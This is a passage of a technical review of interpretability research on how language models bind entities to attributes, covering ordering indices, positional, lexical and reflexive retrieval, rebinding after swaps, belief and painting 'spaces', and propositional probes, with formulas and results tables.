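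However, the term $Bx$ makes the formula magnify the activation's existing coordinates as well as shift them. Dai and colleagues also run a cleaner version that adds only the average difference, within the subspace, between boxes at a later place and boxes at the first place. This is close to a difference vector restricted to two dimensions, and it changes the answers in much the same way.

All these edits start from the first box and apply to the question rather than the passage. Dai and colleagues don't compare their direction with Feng and Steinhardt's vectors, which come from the passage, so the two could differ.

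### What the index counts

An index that rises through the list might measure only how far into the text a word appears. Dai and colleagues test this by putting filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, which moves every box to a later token without changing its place in the list. The coordinate along the ordering direction correlates strongly with place in the list and barely with the length of the filler.

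However, filler at the start moves all the boxes by the same amount, so the coordinate could still measure distance from the start of the list. Another control tests this with two prompts whose target boxes are at the same token position. In one, the same statement about a box appears twice before the target, making the target the second distinct box. In the other, two different boxes come before the target, making it the third. The plot still separates the two targets by order, so the model appears to count distinct entities, not words or sentences.

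The index also seems to exist when the text doesn't bind objects to boxes. Dai and colleagues rewrite the passages so that an object and a box appear together without being related, as in "the bell and Box F are scattered around". The coordinates of neighbouring objects and boxes still correlate almost as strongly as before. The researchers conclude that the direction mainly encodes order and contains little information about the relation itself.

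The shared vectors may just number the items. In that case, the binding lies in how the model uses the numbers. In all the transfer tasks, the first entity goes with the first attribute, the second with the second, and so on, so matching equal numbers always gives the right answer. A harder test would use passages in which the attributes appear in a different order from their entities.

Sharing one number also becomes difficult when an entity has several attributes. In a shorter 2025 version of their study, Dai and colleagues give one box three objects, at the first, third and sixth places in the list, and try to predict all three places from the box's activation. Good predictions take more than 20 components, compared with one or two when each box has one object. In their later work on cells, each attribute needs only the index of its entity and the index of its relation. The box may need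 more components because its activation has to encode three positions, while each attribute has only one.

### An index in the activation is not a position in the text

These findings may seem to contradict position independence, the result that answers hardly change when an experimenter swaps the apparent positions of two names. The two results concern different quantities. In a model with rotary embeddings, the attention score between a question token at position $t$ and a passage token at position $s$ has the form

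$$\text{score}(t,s) = q_t^{\top} R_{s-t}\, k_s,$$

where $q_t$ is the query vector, $k_s$ is the key vector, and $R_{s-t}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. The key comes from the activation at $s$, so it can contain an index such as "second".

Feng and Steinhardt change the positions that determine the rotation but not the activations, so Bob's activation still contains the index "second" when the model treats it as coming from Alice's position. Dai and colleagues change the index in the activation but not the positions. In both cases, the model answers according to the index.

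The model must still work out the index from the order of the text at some earlier point, and neither study explains how.

### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

*Mixing Mechanisms* examines lists of up to 20 groups, each with two or three items, and finds that order explains only part of how models retrieve answers from them. Suppose a passage reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question asks what Tim loves. The model could find the answer in at least three ways:

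- With the positional mechanism, it works out that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves the food or drink from that group. "Positional" here refers to place in the list, as in an ordering ID, and not to token position.
- With the lexical mechanism, it uses the name Tim to find the group that contains him, and retrieves the item bound to that name.
- With the reflexive mechanism, it uses a pointer that leads directly to "tea", which an earlier step has already found.

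The reflexive mechanism is most clearly useful when a question names the object and asks for the person, as in "Who loves tea?" The activations at "Tim" can't contain a copy of "tea", because Tim comes before tea and tokens can't attend to later ones. But the activations at "tea" can hold a pointer to Tim. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model can retrieve that pointer and follow it to Tim.

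All three mechanisms give "tea" in the original example, so the researchers need a second prompt to tell them apart. It reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. They save the activation at the second prompt's last token, just before the model retrieves an answer, and insert it at the same point in the run on the first prompt. Each mechanism would then give a different answer.

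| Mechanism | Information from the second prompt | Match in the first passage | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | Second group | Joe loves jam | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ann loves ale | ale |
| Reflexive | Pointer to "pie" | Pete loves pie | pie |
| None of them | – | Tim loves tea | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because it is also the right answer to the second prompt, so the inserted activation might already contain the word. The researchers replace "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which doesn't occur in the first passage. Inserting the activation at the same layer then no longer produces the second prompt's answer, as expected if the activation holds a pointer with no target in the first passage. Inserting it one layer later makes the model answer "cod", so the model has retrieved the word itself by that layer.

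Attention-blocking experiments on Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, provide further evidence. When the model needs the pointer, stopping the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after that occurrence lowers accuracy to 6 per cent. When the model can use the lexical mechanism, accuracy is still 90 per cent even if that word can't attend to any of the entities in the passage. The model can start a lexical search from the name in the question alone, but it has to get the pointer from the passage.

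### Order works best at the ends of a list

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determines nearly all the answers when the inserted index points to the start or end of the list, but only about 20 per cent when it points to the middle. Many of the remaining answers come from groups near the indexed one, so the positional information there is approximate. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each point to a single group.

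Which of these two mechanisms matters more depends on where the requested item sits in its group. The reflexive mechanism dominates when the item comes first, because the earlier item can't contain a copy of the later one, and the lexical mechanism dominates when it comes last. Both contribute when the item is in the middle of a group of three.

The researchers find this pattern in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The ten tasks cover subjects such as music, transport, chemistry and a Python dictionary. However, the researchers test all nine models on only two tasks, and all ten tasks on only two models, Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-7b-it. The results are consistent across the combinations they tested, which are far fewer than the 90 possible.

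To measure the contribution of each mechanism, they fit a formula to the scores that Gemma-2-2b-it gives to the 20 possible answers in the music task. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups indicated by the three mechanisms. The predicted score for group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

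The first term is a bell curve centred on the positional group, with a width $\sigma$ that can vary along the list. Each of the other terms raises the score of a single group. The table gives the similarity between predicted and actual distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the question asks for the first, second or third item in a group.

| Version of the formula | First item | Second item | Third item |
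|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional term only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact positional group only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

A model of retrieval that always picks the exact positional group does worse than one that gives every group equal probability, because it puts all its probability on one group and is often wrong. But when a bell curve replaces the exact group, the positional term alone reaches 0.69 to 0.84. Order is therefore still important in long lists if treated as an approximate signal.

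The formula predicts averages over 150 interventions for each combination of the three indices, so the 0.95 figure doesn't measure how well it predicts the answer to an individual prompt. The interventions also make the mechanisms point to different groups. In ordinary text they all point to the same group, so a weak positional signal in the middle of the list doesn't mean that the model gets those questions wrong. When the researchers make the positional mechanism agree with whichever other mechanism is strong, the model consistently follows them.

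### Why the middle is harder, and what short lists hide

The middle places are harder to distinguish in the activations themselves. When the researchers project the activations onto their main directions, the first and last groups stand apart and the middle ones overlap. A linear classifier trained to identify a group's place also has trouble with the middle ones, especially in longer lists. In Feng and Steinhardt's grid experiment, LLaMA-13b confused markers that were close together, which suggests why this overlap would hurt retrieval.

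The ends have an advantage even if the signal is equally blurred everywhere, because they have neighbours on only one side. For illustration, suppose the chance of choosing a group falls off with its distance from the right one, along a bell curve of width 1.5. The model would then choose the right group about 27 per cent of the time in the middle of a long list and 42 per cent of the time at either end. In the fitted formula for Gemma, the curve is also narrower at the ends, which increases their advantage.

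In two models, the positional mechanism gets steadily weaker in the middle of the list as the number of groups increases from 3 to 20. A longer list also means more text, so the researchers separately insert filler sentences between the groups. The filler weakens the lexical mechanism and makes positional answers and near misses slightly more common. With 10,000 tokens of filler, however, positional information almost disappears from the first half of the list, except for the first group.

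Feng and Steinhardt's experiments use lists of two or three pairs, where an order code works best because each pair is either first, last or the only one in the middle. Their results are sound for lists this short, but they can't show whether the same vectors would account for most of the binding in a list of 20 pairs.

The erasure step of the transfer test could help show what information the shared vectors carry. In a long list, subtracting difference vectors should remove order but leave lexical and reflexive information. If accuracy on the middle pairs stayed well above chance after the subtraction, the vectors would carry only part of the binding. Adding vectors from another task could restore only that part, so a high final accuracy could overstate the transfer.

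*Mixing Mechanisms* also shows that the passage contains the information that such a test would need to separate. In one experiment on Gemma-2-2b-it, one passage puts the pen in box A and then the ball in box Q, and a second passage gives the same facts in reverse order. The researchers replace the activations at each box label in the first passage with those at the same label in the second. Q is still linked to the ball but now has the index "first". When asked where the ball is, the model tends to answer A, which now has the index "second". A companion experiment changes the lexical information and keeps the order. Both order and lexical information affect the answer in layers 12 to 19. The order code is therefore in the passage, where Feng and Steinhardt measure their vectors, as well as in the question, where Dai and colleagues find theirs.

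### Separate subspaces for order and identity

If the model uses both order and identity, both should affect the match between queries and keys in its attention heads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* isolates them with a method that compares matching and mismatching keys. For a query $q$, the researchers take a key $k^{+}$ that matches it in some feature and a key $k^{-}$ that doesn't, and compute

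$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q(k^{+})^{\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q(k^{-})^{\top}\big].$$

Whatever the two keys share cancels out. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions that represent the feature in queries and in keys, and the number of large singular values gives the dimension of the subspace.

They apply this to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, with prompts that place nine objects in nine boxes. In Llama, they select nine heads that attend to the correct box at least 30 per cent of the time. The queries come from the last token of the prompt and the keys from the box labels.

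To isolate identity, one test copies a prompt and replaces the object throughout, so that "jam" becomes "pen" in both the passage and the question. The box has the same place in both versions, so only the object differs. To isolate order, another test uses the same object in every question, shuffles the list from prompt to prompt, and compares the box in the right place with boxes in other places.

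The order subspace usually has two or three dimensions, and the identity subspace nine or ten. This fits the information each carries, since representing places on a scale needs few dimensions and telling many unrelated words apart needs more. The size of the identity subspace levels off as the researchers include more objects, so finding nine or ten dimensions for nine objects doesn't mean that each object has its own dimension.

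The comparison for order could pick up a direction specific to the queried object, because the box in the right place is also the box that contains that object. The researchers reduce this risk by testing the subspace on questions about objects they did not use to find it. They swap the parts of the keys that lie in the subspace between the correct box and another box chosen at random. Attention partly shifts to the other box, although a direction specific to the original object should have had little effect.

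Exchanging the identity parts also shifts some of the attention, and exchanging both shifts most of it. Exchanging random subspaces of the same dimensions has almost no effect. These tests measure attention rather than the model's answers, and the two subspaces together don't explain all of the attention score.

The result suggests that the two codes could transfer differently. A vector for "second" could be useful unchanged in a passage about food or countries, but a vector for "jam" would help only where the text mentions jam. For identity, tasks could therefore generally share at most a set of directions, with different vectors along them. The study doesn't test either kind of transfer, because all its binding prompts concern objects in boxes.

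### Sorting prompts by whether the order account holds

An average score hides the difference between the ends and the middle of a list. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Puyin, Tan and colleagues (2026) offer a way to find such differences without knowing in advance where to look. They treat prompts as points in a graph and test every pair. If the positional account is right, inserting the last-token activation from one prompt into a second should make the model give the answer from the corresponding place in the second prompt's list. They connect two prompts only if this works in both directions.

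They apply the method to Gemma-2-2B-Instruct with ten groups of people, containers and drinks, using only prompts that the model answers correctly. Of the possible connections, 24 per cent exist. This measure is strict because, if the two directions were independent, an intervention that worked half the time in each direction would work in both only about a quarter of the time.

The connections are spread very unevenly. An algorithm that searches for sets in which at least 98 per cent of pairs are connected finds one consisting mostly of questions about groups near the ends. The researchers use such sets to train a classifier that predicts whether a new prompt belongs to the well-explained set. Given only the queried group's position, the classifier accepts prompts about the first three groups and the last one, and rejects those about the six in between. Among the prompts it accepts, 90 per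 cent of interventions succeed and 81 per cent of pairs are connected.

A second classifier uses features extracted from the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. It raises these figures to 98 and 97 per cent. Place in the list is therefore a good guide to when the positional account holds, but the activations contain more information about when it does.

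The same sorting could make transfer tests on longer lists easier to interpret. If vectors from FRUITS worked only for prompts in the well-explained set, they might fail on the other prompts because the order code in CAPITALS is limited, rather than because the two tasks differ.

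## Which binding tasks are solved in a different way?

In at least one task, which has a multiple-choice format, a model seems not to use binding IDs. In other tasks, one index per pair isn't enough, because an entity has several attributes, the pairings change partway through, or a fact holds only in a picture or in someone's mind. The evidence suggests that models still use an index in these tasks but add something to it. However, the studies measure the vectors separately in each task, so they can show that the mechanism is similar, but not that the vectors are the same as those found on simple pairs.

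### Multiple-choice options

Feng and Steinhardt found the exception in a sentiment task. The prompt lists two options, "Positive" and "Negative", each with a letter, then gives a film review, and the model answers with the letter of the option that fits. The options are the entities and the letters are the attributes. Because the options come before the review, the model has to bind each letter to its option before it has the information to choose between them.

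The experiment uses two lists that differ only in their letters:

| Line | Target list | Source list |
|---|---|---|
| First | C: Negative | A: Negative |
| Second | A: Positive | C: Positive |

Feng and Steinhardt run the model on the target list but replace the activations at the end of each line with those from the source list. They vary how far back the replacement reaches and count how often the model answers according to the source list. It almost never does when they replace nothing, and nearly always does when they replace both lines entirely. But replacing only the whitespace and the "ative" of "Negative" is enough to switch almost all the answers.

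The text at those tokens is the same in both lists, so the words themselves can't explain the switch. The activations can still differ, because attention has brought in information from earlier in the line, including the letter. Under the binding ID hypothesis, this shouldn't matter. "Negative" is the first option in both lists, so its activations should hold the same content and the same index, and replacing them should change nothing:

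$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{binding IDs:}\quad & \Gamma_E(\text{Negative}, 0) \;\rightarrow\; \Gamma_E(\text{Negative}, 0)\\
\text{direct binding:}\quad & \Lambda(\text{Negative}, \text{C}) \;\rightarrow\; \Lambda(\text{Negative}, \text{A})
\end{aligned}
$$

Feng and Steinhardt conclude that the model writes the letter itself into the option's activations. This mechanism, which they call direct binding, replaces the shared index here.

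The experiment leaves one alternative open. The model might give each letter a fixed marker, regardless of its place in the list, and put the same marker on the matching option. "Negative" would then carry A's marker in the source list and C's in the target list, and the replacement would have the same effect. Replacing the activations at C with those of a letter that isn't on the list, such as E, would distinguish the two accounts. The model should still answer C if "Negative" holds the letter itself, but if it holds only a marker, no letter in the list would have a matching one.

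A larger problem is that the model changed along with the task. LLaMA-30b, which produced most of the binding ID results, couldn't handle options placed before the review, so Feng and Steinhardt used Tulu-13b, a smaller model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Direct binding might therefore come from the model and not from the multiple-choice format. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* provides some indirect evidence against this. In one test, it predicts which of two people a gender belongs to from the activations of Tulu-2-13B, a later model of the same size, with an accuracy of about 0.95. This suggests that instruction tuning doesn't prevent a model from encoding an entity index, but the result comes from decoding a different version of the model. Running CAPITALS on Tulu-13b would be a better check.

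It's also unclear why multiple choice would be solved differently. SHAPES also puts the attribute before the entity, just as multiple choice puts the letter before its option, and its vectors transfer to CAPITALS fairly well. FRUITS also has an answer that is a word copied from the prompt. Perhaps models learn a shortcut for lettered lists because their training data contains many of them, though nobody seems to have tested this.

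### Several attributes for one entity

According to *Cell-Based Representation*, models index the relation as well as the entity when a passage links each entity to several attributes. Suppose a passage says that a boot is manufactured in Mexico, designed in Jordan, exported to Turkey and banned in India, and then gives four countries each for a radio and a chair. If the boot and its four countries were marked only by one shared index, the model could find the four countries but couldn't tell which is the country of design. With two indices, Jordan has entity index 1, for the boot, and relation index 2, for design.

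To find these indices, the researchers generate 1,000 short stories for each of five domains and collect the activations at every attribute, mostly from layer 15. They then apply partial least squares, which finds directions along which the activations and the two indices vary together. In both Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two to five directions are enough to predict the indices almost perfectly. Along the first two directions, the attributes form a rough grid, with entities on one axis and relations on the other.

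The researchers test whether the model uses these indices by asking analogy questions. In one passage, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The question is "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" To answer "Berlin", the model has to work out from "Perm" that the question is about where people live, and then apply this to Jose.

The researchers then shift the activation at the example answer, here "Perm", from one relation index to the next. If $W$ projects activations onto the subspace, the shift is an average difference within it:

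$$
s_{j\to j+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\big(W h_{j+1}^{(m)} - W h_j^{(m)}\big), \qquad h_j^{*} = h_j + \alpha W^{\top} s_{j\to j+1}.
$$

This is much like a difference vector restricted to a few directions. In one example, moving "Australia" from the first relation to the second changes the answer from China to France. Across all five domains, the shift lowers the score of the original answer and raises that of the expected one. Shifting the entity index at the name in the question works the same way, as does shifting either index at the last token. The researchers search for the best value of $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 1.6, so the results are stronger evidence for the direction of the shift than for its size.

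The grid suggests a simple extension of the additive formula, in which an attribute carries one vector for its entity and another for its relation:

$$
\Gamma_A(a, i, j) \approx f_A(a) + u(i) + w(j).
$$

However, the relation vector may not be a binding ID of the kind Feng and Steinhardt describe, which is an abstract index that is supposed to be independent of content. The researchers built another set of passages in which some relations are close in meaning, such as "works as" and "serves as", and others are not, such as "hates being". Attributes with similar relations lie close together in the subspace, so the vector evidently depends on content.

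The sample passages also introduce each domain's relations in a fixed order. Manufacture always comes first and design second, so "the second relation" and "design" are the same label. The researchers try to separate order from surface position by shuffling the attributes of the second and third entities. A projection fitted on the shuffled passages predicts the original indices with an $R^2$ of about 0.8, and the reverse also works. They take this as evidence that the index records the order in which the passage introduced the relations. But a code for the meaning of each relation would survive the shuffle just as well. Testing which explanation is right would require passages that introduce design before manufacture about half the time. The entity index doesn't have this problem, because the researchers pick the entities at random.

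### Boxes whose contents change

Pairings can also change within a passage. In one example from *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Box R contains the rabbit, Box S the sock and Box T the toy. The next sentence is an instruction to swap the items in Box S and Box R, and the question is what Box R contains. The model could update the pairings as soon as it reads about the swap, or leave them unchanged and apply the swap only when a question requires it.

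The model can't go back and change the markers on "Box R" and "rabbit", because activations at earlier tokens don't depend on later text. If it does update the pairings immediately, it has to store the new ones somewhere in or after the swap sentence. The researchers argue for the other option, which they write as a rule for exchanging indices:

$$
\rho(0) = 1, \qquad \rho(1) = 0, \qquad \rho(2) = 2.
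$$

When asked about Box R, the model starts from index 0, uses the rule to change it to 1, and retrieves the sock, which has had index 1 all along.

The researchers look for this process in Gemma2-9B by patching activations between prompts. Information about the object reaches the answer directly from the object's first mention, while information about the two boxes matters mainly from the swap sentence onwards. If the model had built new pairings, information about the object should pass through an updated representation of its box, but they find no sign of that.

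They also patch the full stop after the swap sentence. This affects the answer for the box in the original question but not for the others, whereas patching the colon after "Answer" has a stronger effect for all three boxes. The result at the colon isn't very informative, since by then the model has read the question and would be close to an answer on either account. The result at the full stop is more useful because patching a complete set of new pairings stored there should have changed the answers for every box, although the test could have missed pairings spread over several tokens.

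With only 38 of its 672 attention heads intact and the output of the rest replaced with averages, the model still reaches an accuracy of 0.89 on this task. The full model reaches 1.00, and 38 heads chosen at random reach 0.34. One group of heads at the final colon seems to pass on the location of the answer, not the object itself. When these heads receive the attention pattern from a prompt whose answer is the first object listed, the score of "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt, rises by 6.79. In a control, the pattern comes from a prompt with different objects but the answer in the same position as in the original, and the score of that prompt's answer rises by only 0.26.

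The remaining question is whether these heads find the location by matching indices. If they do, shifting only the query or only the keys by the average differences described earlier should send attention to the wrong pair. If both are shifted, the effects should cancel out. The table gives the change in the log ratio of attention on the wrong pair to attention on the right one. For example, a change of 2.66 means the ratio grew about fourteenfold.

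| Model | Query shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama3.2-3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Gemma2-9B shows the expected pattern clearly, though the query shift changes which pair gets the most attention in only 47 per cent of cases. Gemma3-12B shows the same pattern, but the effects are small. In the Llama models, shifting the query has no more effect than shifting it in a random direction, and shifting both the query and the keys doesn't cancel the effect. The researchers conclude that Llama carries binding information mainly in the keys. That may be right, but the keys need something in the query to match, and the researchers haven't found it in Llama.

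They also warn that the method may be at fault. Averaging assumes that an index corresponds to a fixed direction. If a model encodes the index nonlinearly, spreads it over several subspaces or changes the code from layer to layer, the averages will understate the index's role. The key averages also pool boxes with objects, whose binding vectors need not be equal in Feng and Steinhardt's formula. Any of these problems could explain the weak results for Llama.

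The pair index therefore seems to remain in use after a swap, with an added step that redirects the search. The evidence comes from a test with a single swap of one-word objects and a larger test with more boxes and a second swap as a distraction.

### Beliefs, pictures and stories

The redirecting step resembles what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. According to the rebinding study, a later token holds a pointer and an earlier token holds a matching address. The match makes the model attend to the earlier token and read out the information stored there, called the payload.

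*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) describes how Llama-3-70B uses lookbacks in stories about what people believe. Suppose Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model gives ordering IDs to the characters, the objects and their contents. When asked what Bob thinks is in the jar, the model uses Bob and the jar together as the pointer and retrieves the ID of the beer. A separate lookback deals with whether one character can see what another does, but the information it carries is only partly understood.

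According to this description, the model extends the order code, since it needs two IDs to find one item. The scheme is similar to the grid of entities and relations, with a character and an object in place of an entity and a relation.

Steele and colleagues study a different problem, in which one entity has two values for the same property, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." An index for the cup can't separate the colours, because both belong to the cup. The relation is also the same. The two statements hold in different settings, which Steele and colleagues call spaces, after the linguist Gilles Fauconnier's theory of mental spaces. Phrases such as "Alice believes", "yesterday" and "if things were different" introduce other spaces.

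They propose that the model stores each colour in a common format, the value slot, and uses a separate code, the router, to select which space to read from. To find the router, they use distributed alignment search. This leaves the model unchanged and trains a small set of directions until exchanging the activations along them between two prompts changes the answer as intended. In Qwen2.5-3B, the exchange gave the painting's colour in these shares of held-out cases:

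| Directions exchanged | Share giving the painting's colour |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 0.58 |
| The mean difference between the spaces | 0.58 |
| One learned direction | 0.88 |
| Two learned directions | 0.97 |
| Four learned directions | 1.00 |

The mean difference did no better than a random direction, although the model clearly has usable directions for the space. This matters for the Llama results on swapped boxes, because a failure with averaged vectors needn't mean that the code is missing. Learned directions have the opposite weakness, since training can find directions that change the output even if the model doesn't normally use them. Random directions are a weak control for this because they haven't been optimized.

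Transfer is a better check, since training on one kind of space doesn't aim at the others. Steele and colleagues train eight directions on one kind, such as hypotheticals, and apply them unchanged to beliefs, the past, paintings and so on. They score the result against random directions and against the original kind:

$$
\text{transfer index} = \frac{\text{flip rate on other kinds} - \text{random flip rate}}{\text{flip rate on the same kind} - \text{random flip rate}}.
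$$

The average was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. The researchers had set 0.7 beforehand as the minimum for calling the mechanism shared. Pythia's average was well above that threshold, but Qwen's and Falcon's were only just above it, and the lowest of three runs for each fell below it. Directions trained on paintings transferred worst. Directions trained on the past also worked on the future in 81 to 90 per cent of cases, although the future was a kind of space that wasn't in the original set.

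A control on paintings tested whether the exchanged directions carry a colour from one prompt to the other instead of selecting a space. It used activations from a prompt with a different colour. The answer changed to the painting's colour in the receiving prompt, and the other prompt's colour rarely appeared.

It is less certain what the shared directions encode. Each passage contrasts reality with only one other space, so the directions might encode only "not in reality", which would be useful for both paintings and beliefs. Another experiment, on larger models, compares what Alice believes now with what she used to believe. The learned routers don't transfer at all, and each changes only the answer for its own space, but directions for the stored value transfer at 0.90 or more, compared with 0.03 for random directions. The researchers point out that a router trained to separate two spaces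 will pick out whatever distinguishes them, so the lack of transfer doesn't rule out a shared component.

Steele and colleagues say that the space code is not entity binding. It adds to the entity's representation almost independently, since the sum of one entity term and one space term explains 92 to 95 per cent of the variation they measure. A direction that separates a film from reality for some properties, such as hair or wealth, also separates them for other properties. The model thus seems to add the space code to whatever ties the cup to its colours. The study doesn't test whether that tie uses the binding vectors found on simple pairs.

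Their work also suggests that control over one use of a stored fact doesn't guarantee control over another. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that sends blue and green things to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. Directions trained to change the colour the model reports changed every report but none of the decisions between Anna and Ben. Directions trained on the decisions changed all of those and about a third of the reports. The two uses were less cleanly separated in Falcon3-3B.

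In Feng and Steinhardt's experiment on LLaMA-65b, by contrast, swapping binding indices also reversed conclusions that the model had to infer, possibly because the swap links each person to a different country but leaves the country's representation intact, so every later step uses the new country. The learned colour directions may replace only the part of the colour's representation that the model needs to report the colour.

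### When one index is enough

In the tasks that binding vectors transfer between, each entity has one attribute, the pairing never changes, and everything holds in the same world. These tasks require only one index per pair. When a task involves several relations, a swap or a painting, these indices can't determine the answer, so the model must use further information. Interestingly, models seem to build on the indices in these cases instead of using an entirely different mechanism.

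Multiple choice doesn't fit this explanation. Two options with two letters have the same structure as two people with two countries, so one index per pair would be enough, but Tulu-13b apparently copies the letter instead. We can tell from a task's structure when a pair index is insufficient, but not whether a model will use one when it is sufficient.

Reuse could be tested directly in the other tasks. One could measure difference vectors on passages with one country per product, then use them to exchange the entity indices of the boot's four countries with those of the radio's four. If the entity direction in the grid is the old binding vector, the model should name Jordan as the country where the radio was designed. It should not confuse design with export, because the relation vectors would be unchanged. For boxes, one could exchange the objects' indices before the swap and check whether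 the swap then applies to the altered pairings.

Which tasks are solved differently matters to anyone using binding vectors to infer what a model treats as true. After the swap, the activations in the opening sentences still pair Box R with the rabbit, but the model answers "sock". In the passage about the painting, the cup's index would lead to both blue and green. Someone reading pair indices would also need to know about the swap or the painting, and there may be no pair index to read for Tulu-13b's lettered options.

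## Does a binding subspace found on templates hold for natural text and other languages?

A binding subspace found on simple English sentences also works on short stories and their Spanish translations, though with more errors. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used such a subspace to read facts about two people from a model's activations. They recovered all six facts in 55 per cent of the stories and 26 per cent of the translations. Binding accounts for only part of the shortfall, because the method had misidentified the foods in more than half of the Spanish passages that failed.

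### From activations to statements

Feng and colleagues want to turn activations into statements such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy) without asking the model a question. Their passages draw on 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, which allow 4,260 statements. They recognize the words separately and then work out which belong together, instead of training a classifier for each statement. They call this method a propositional probe.

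The probe that recognizes a word is a direction, computed by averaging the activations at that word in layer 20 of the model's 40 layers and subtracting the average for all words of the same kind. Italy and Japan, for example, have separate directions. A token counts as the country whose direction has the largest dot product with the token's activation, or as no country if all the products fall below a threshold. Names, foods and occupations have their own probes.

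For each country, food or occupation found this way, the researchers pick the name with the highest binding similarity to it. The kind of word determines the relation, so a country gives LivesIn, a food gives LikesToEat and an occupation gives WorksAs.

### Finding the subspace from the model's sensitivity

Difference vectors can't supply the binding similarity because they show only how the markers on two people differ, not which marker on a country goes with which marker on a person. Feng and colleagues therefore measure which changes to a person and a country make the model treat the two as a pair.

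They start with a passage such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." and erase the binding by moving each pair of markers to its midpoint. Then they push the two people apart by a vector $x$ and the two countries apart by a vector $y$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{John:}\quad & +\tfrac12\Delta_E + x, & \qquad \text{Mary:}\quad & -\tfrac12\Delta_E - x,\\
\text{Spain:}\quad & +\tfrac12\Delta_A + y, & \qquad \text{Singapore:}\quad & -\tfrac12\Delta_A - y.
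\end{aligned}
$$

Let $F(x,y)$ be the probability that the model gives the right country, averaged over questions about both people and over 20 passages. With no push, the model guesses and $F$ is 0.5. Pushing only the people apart shouldn't help, because the countries still carry the same marker, and the same goes for pushing only the countries. What matters is the combination, so for small changes

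$$F(x,y) \approx \tfrac12 + x^{\top} H y, \qquad H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F.$$

The matrix $H$ records how strongly the model responds to each combination of a direction at the person and a direction at the country. It is part of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, so the researchers call their method Hessian-based. A singular value decomposition, $H = USV^{\top}$, ranks the directions by their effect, and they keep the top 50 of 5,120. The similarity between tokens $s$ and $t$ is then

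$$d(s,t) = Z_s^{\top} U S^2 U^{\top} Z_t,$$

where $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ are the activations at layer 15. The formula uses the directions for people, $U$, on both tokens. Feng and colleagues suspect that a person and the matching country have the same marker at that layer, and that the country's marker changes before the model uses it at around layer 30.

To check that the model uses these directions, Feng and colleagues swapped the parts of two people's activations that lie in the subspace. This swapped the people's countries, even in passages with three people, although the researchers had computed $H$ from passages with two. Directions trained by distributed alignment search on two-person passages could swap the first and second person but not the second and third, so the sensitivity method seems to find directions beyond those in its own data. However, the similarity scores didn't clearly separate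 the second and third person, and the researchers say the method may be too noisy for more than two people.

### Results on stories and translations

Each passage gives the country, favourite food and occupation of two people. The simplest version states these six facts in six short sentences. GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote the sentences as one-paragraph stories and then translated them into Spanish. In one story, Carol lives in the Italian countryside among apple orchards. The Spanish version uses "manzanas", but the probe learned its direction for apples from the English word.

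Feng and colleagues study Tulu-2-13b. For comparison, they also prompt the model, asking which names appear and then what each person's country, food and occupation are, and they restrict the answers to the right kind of word. They score both methods by exact match, the share of passages with every fact right, and by the Jaccard index, the number of correct statements divided by the number of distinct statements in the output and answer key combined. Each cell below gives exact match, then the Jaccard index.

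| Method | Templates | Stories | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.40 / 0.78 |
| Propositional probe | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.55 / 0.90 | 0.26 / 0.78 |
| With a trained 50-dimensional subspace | 0.00 / 0.35 | 0.01 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.34 |
| With a random 50-dimensional subspace | 0.00 / 0.33 | 0.00 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.29 |

Exact match and the Jaccard index give different impressions because a single error fails an exact match. If the probe assigns one of the six facts to the wrong person, the Jaccard index is still 5/7, or 0.71. Passages that fail exact match have an average Jaccard index of about 0.78 for the stories and 0.70 for the translations, so a typical failure has roughly one error.

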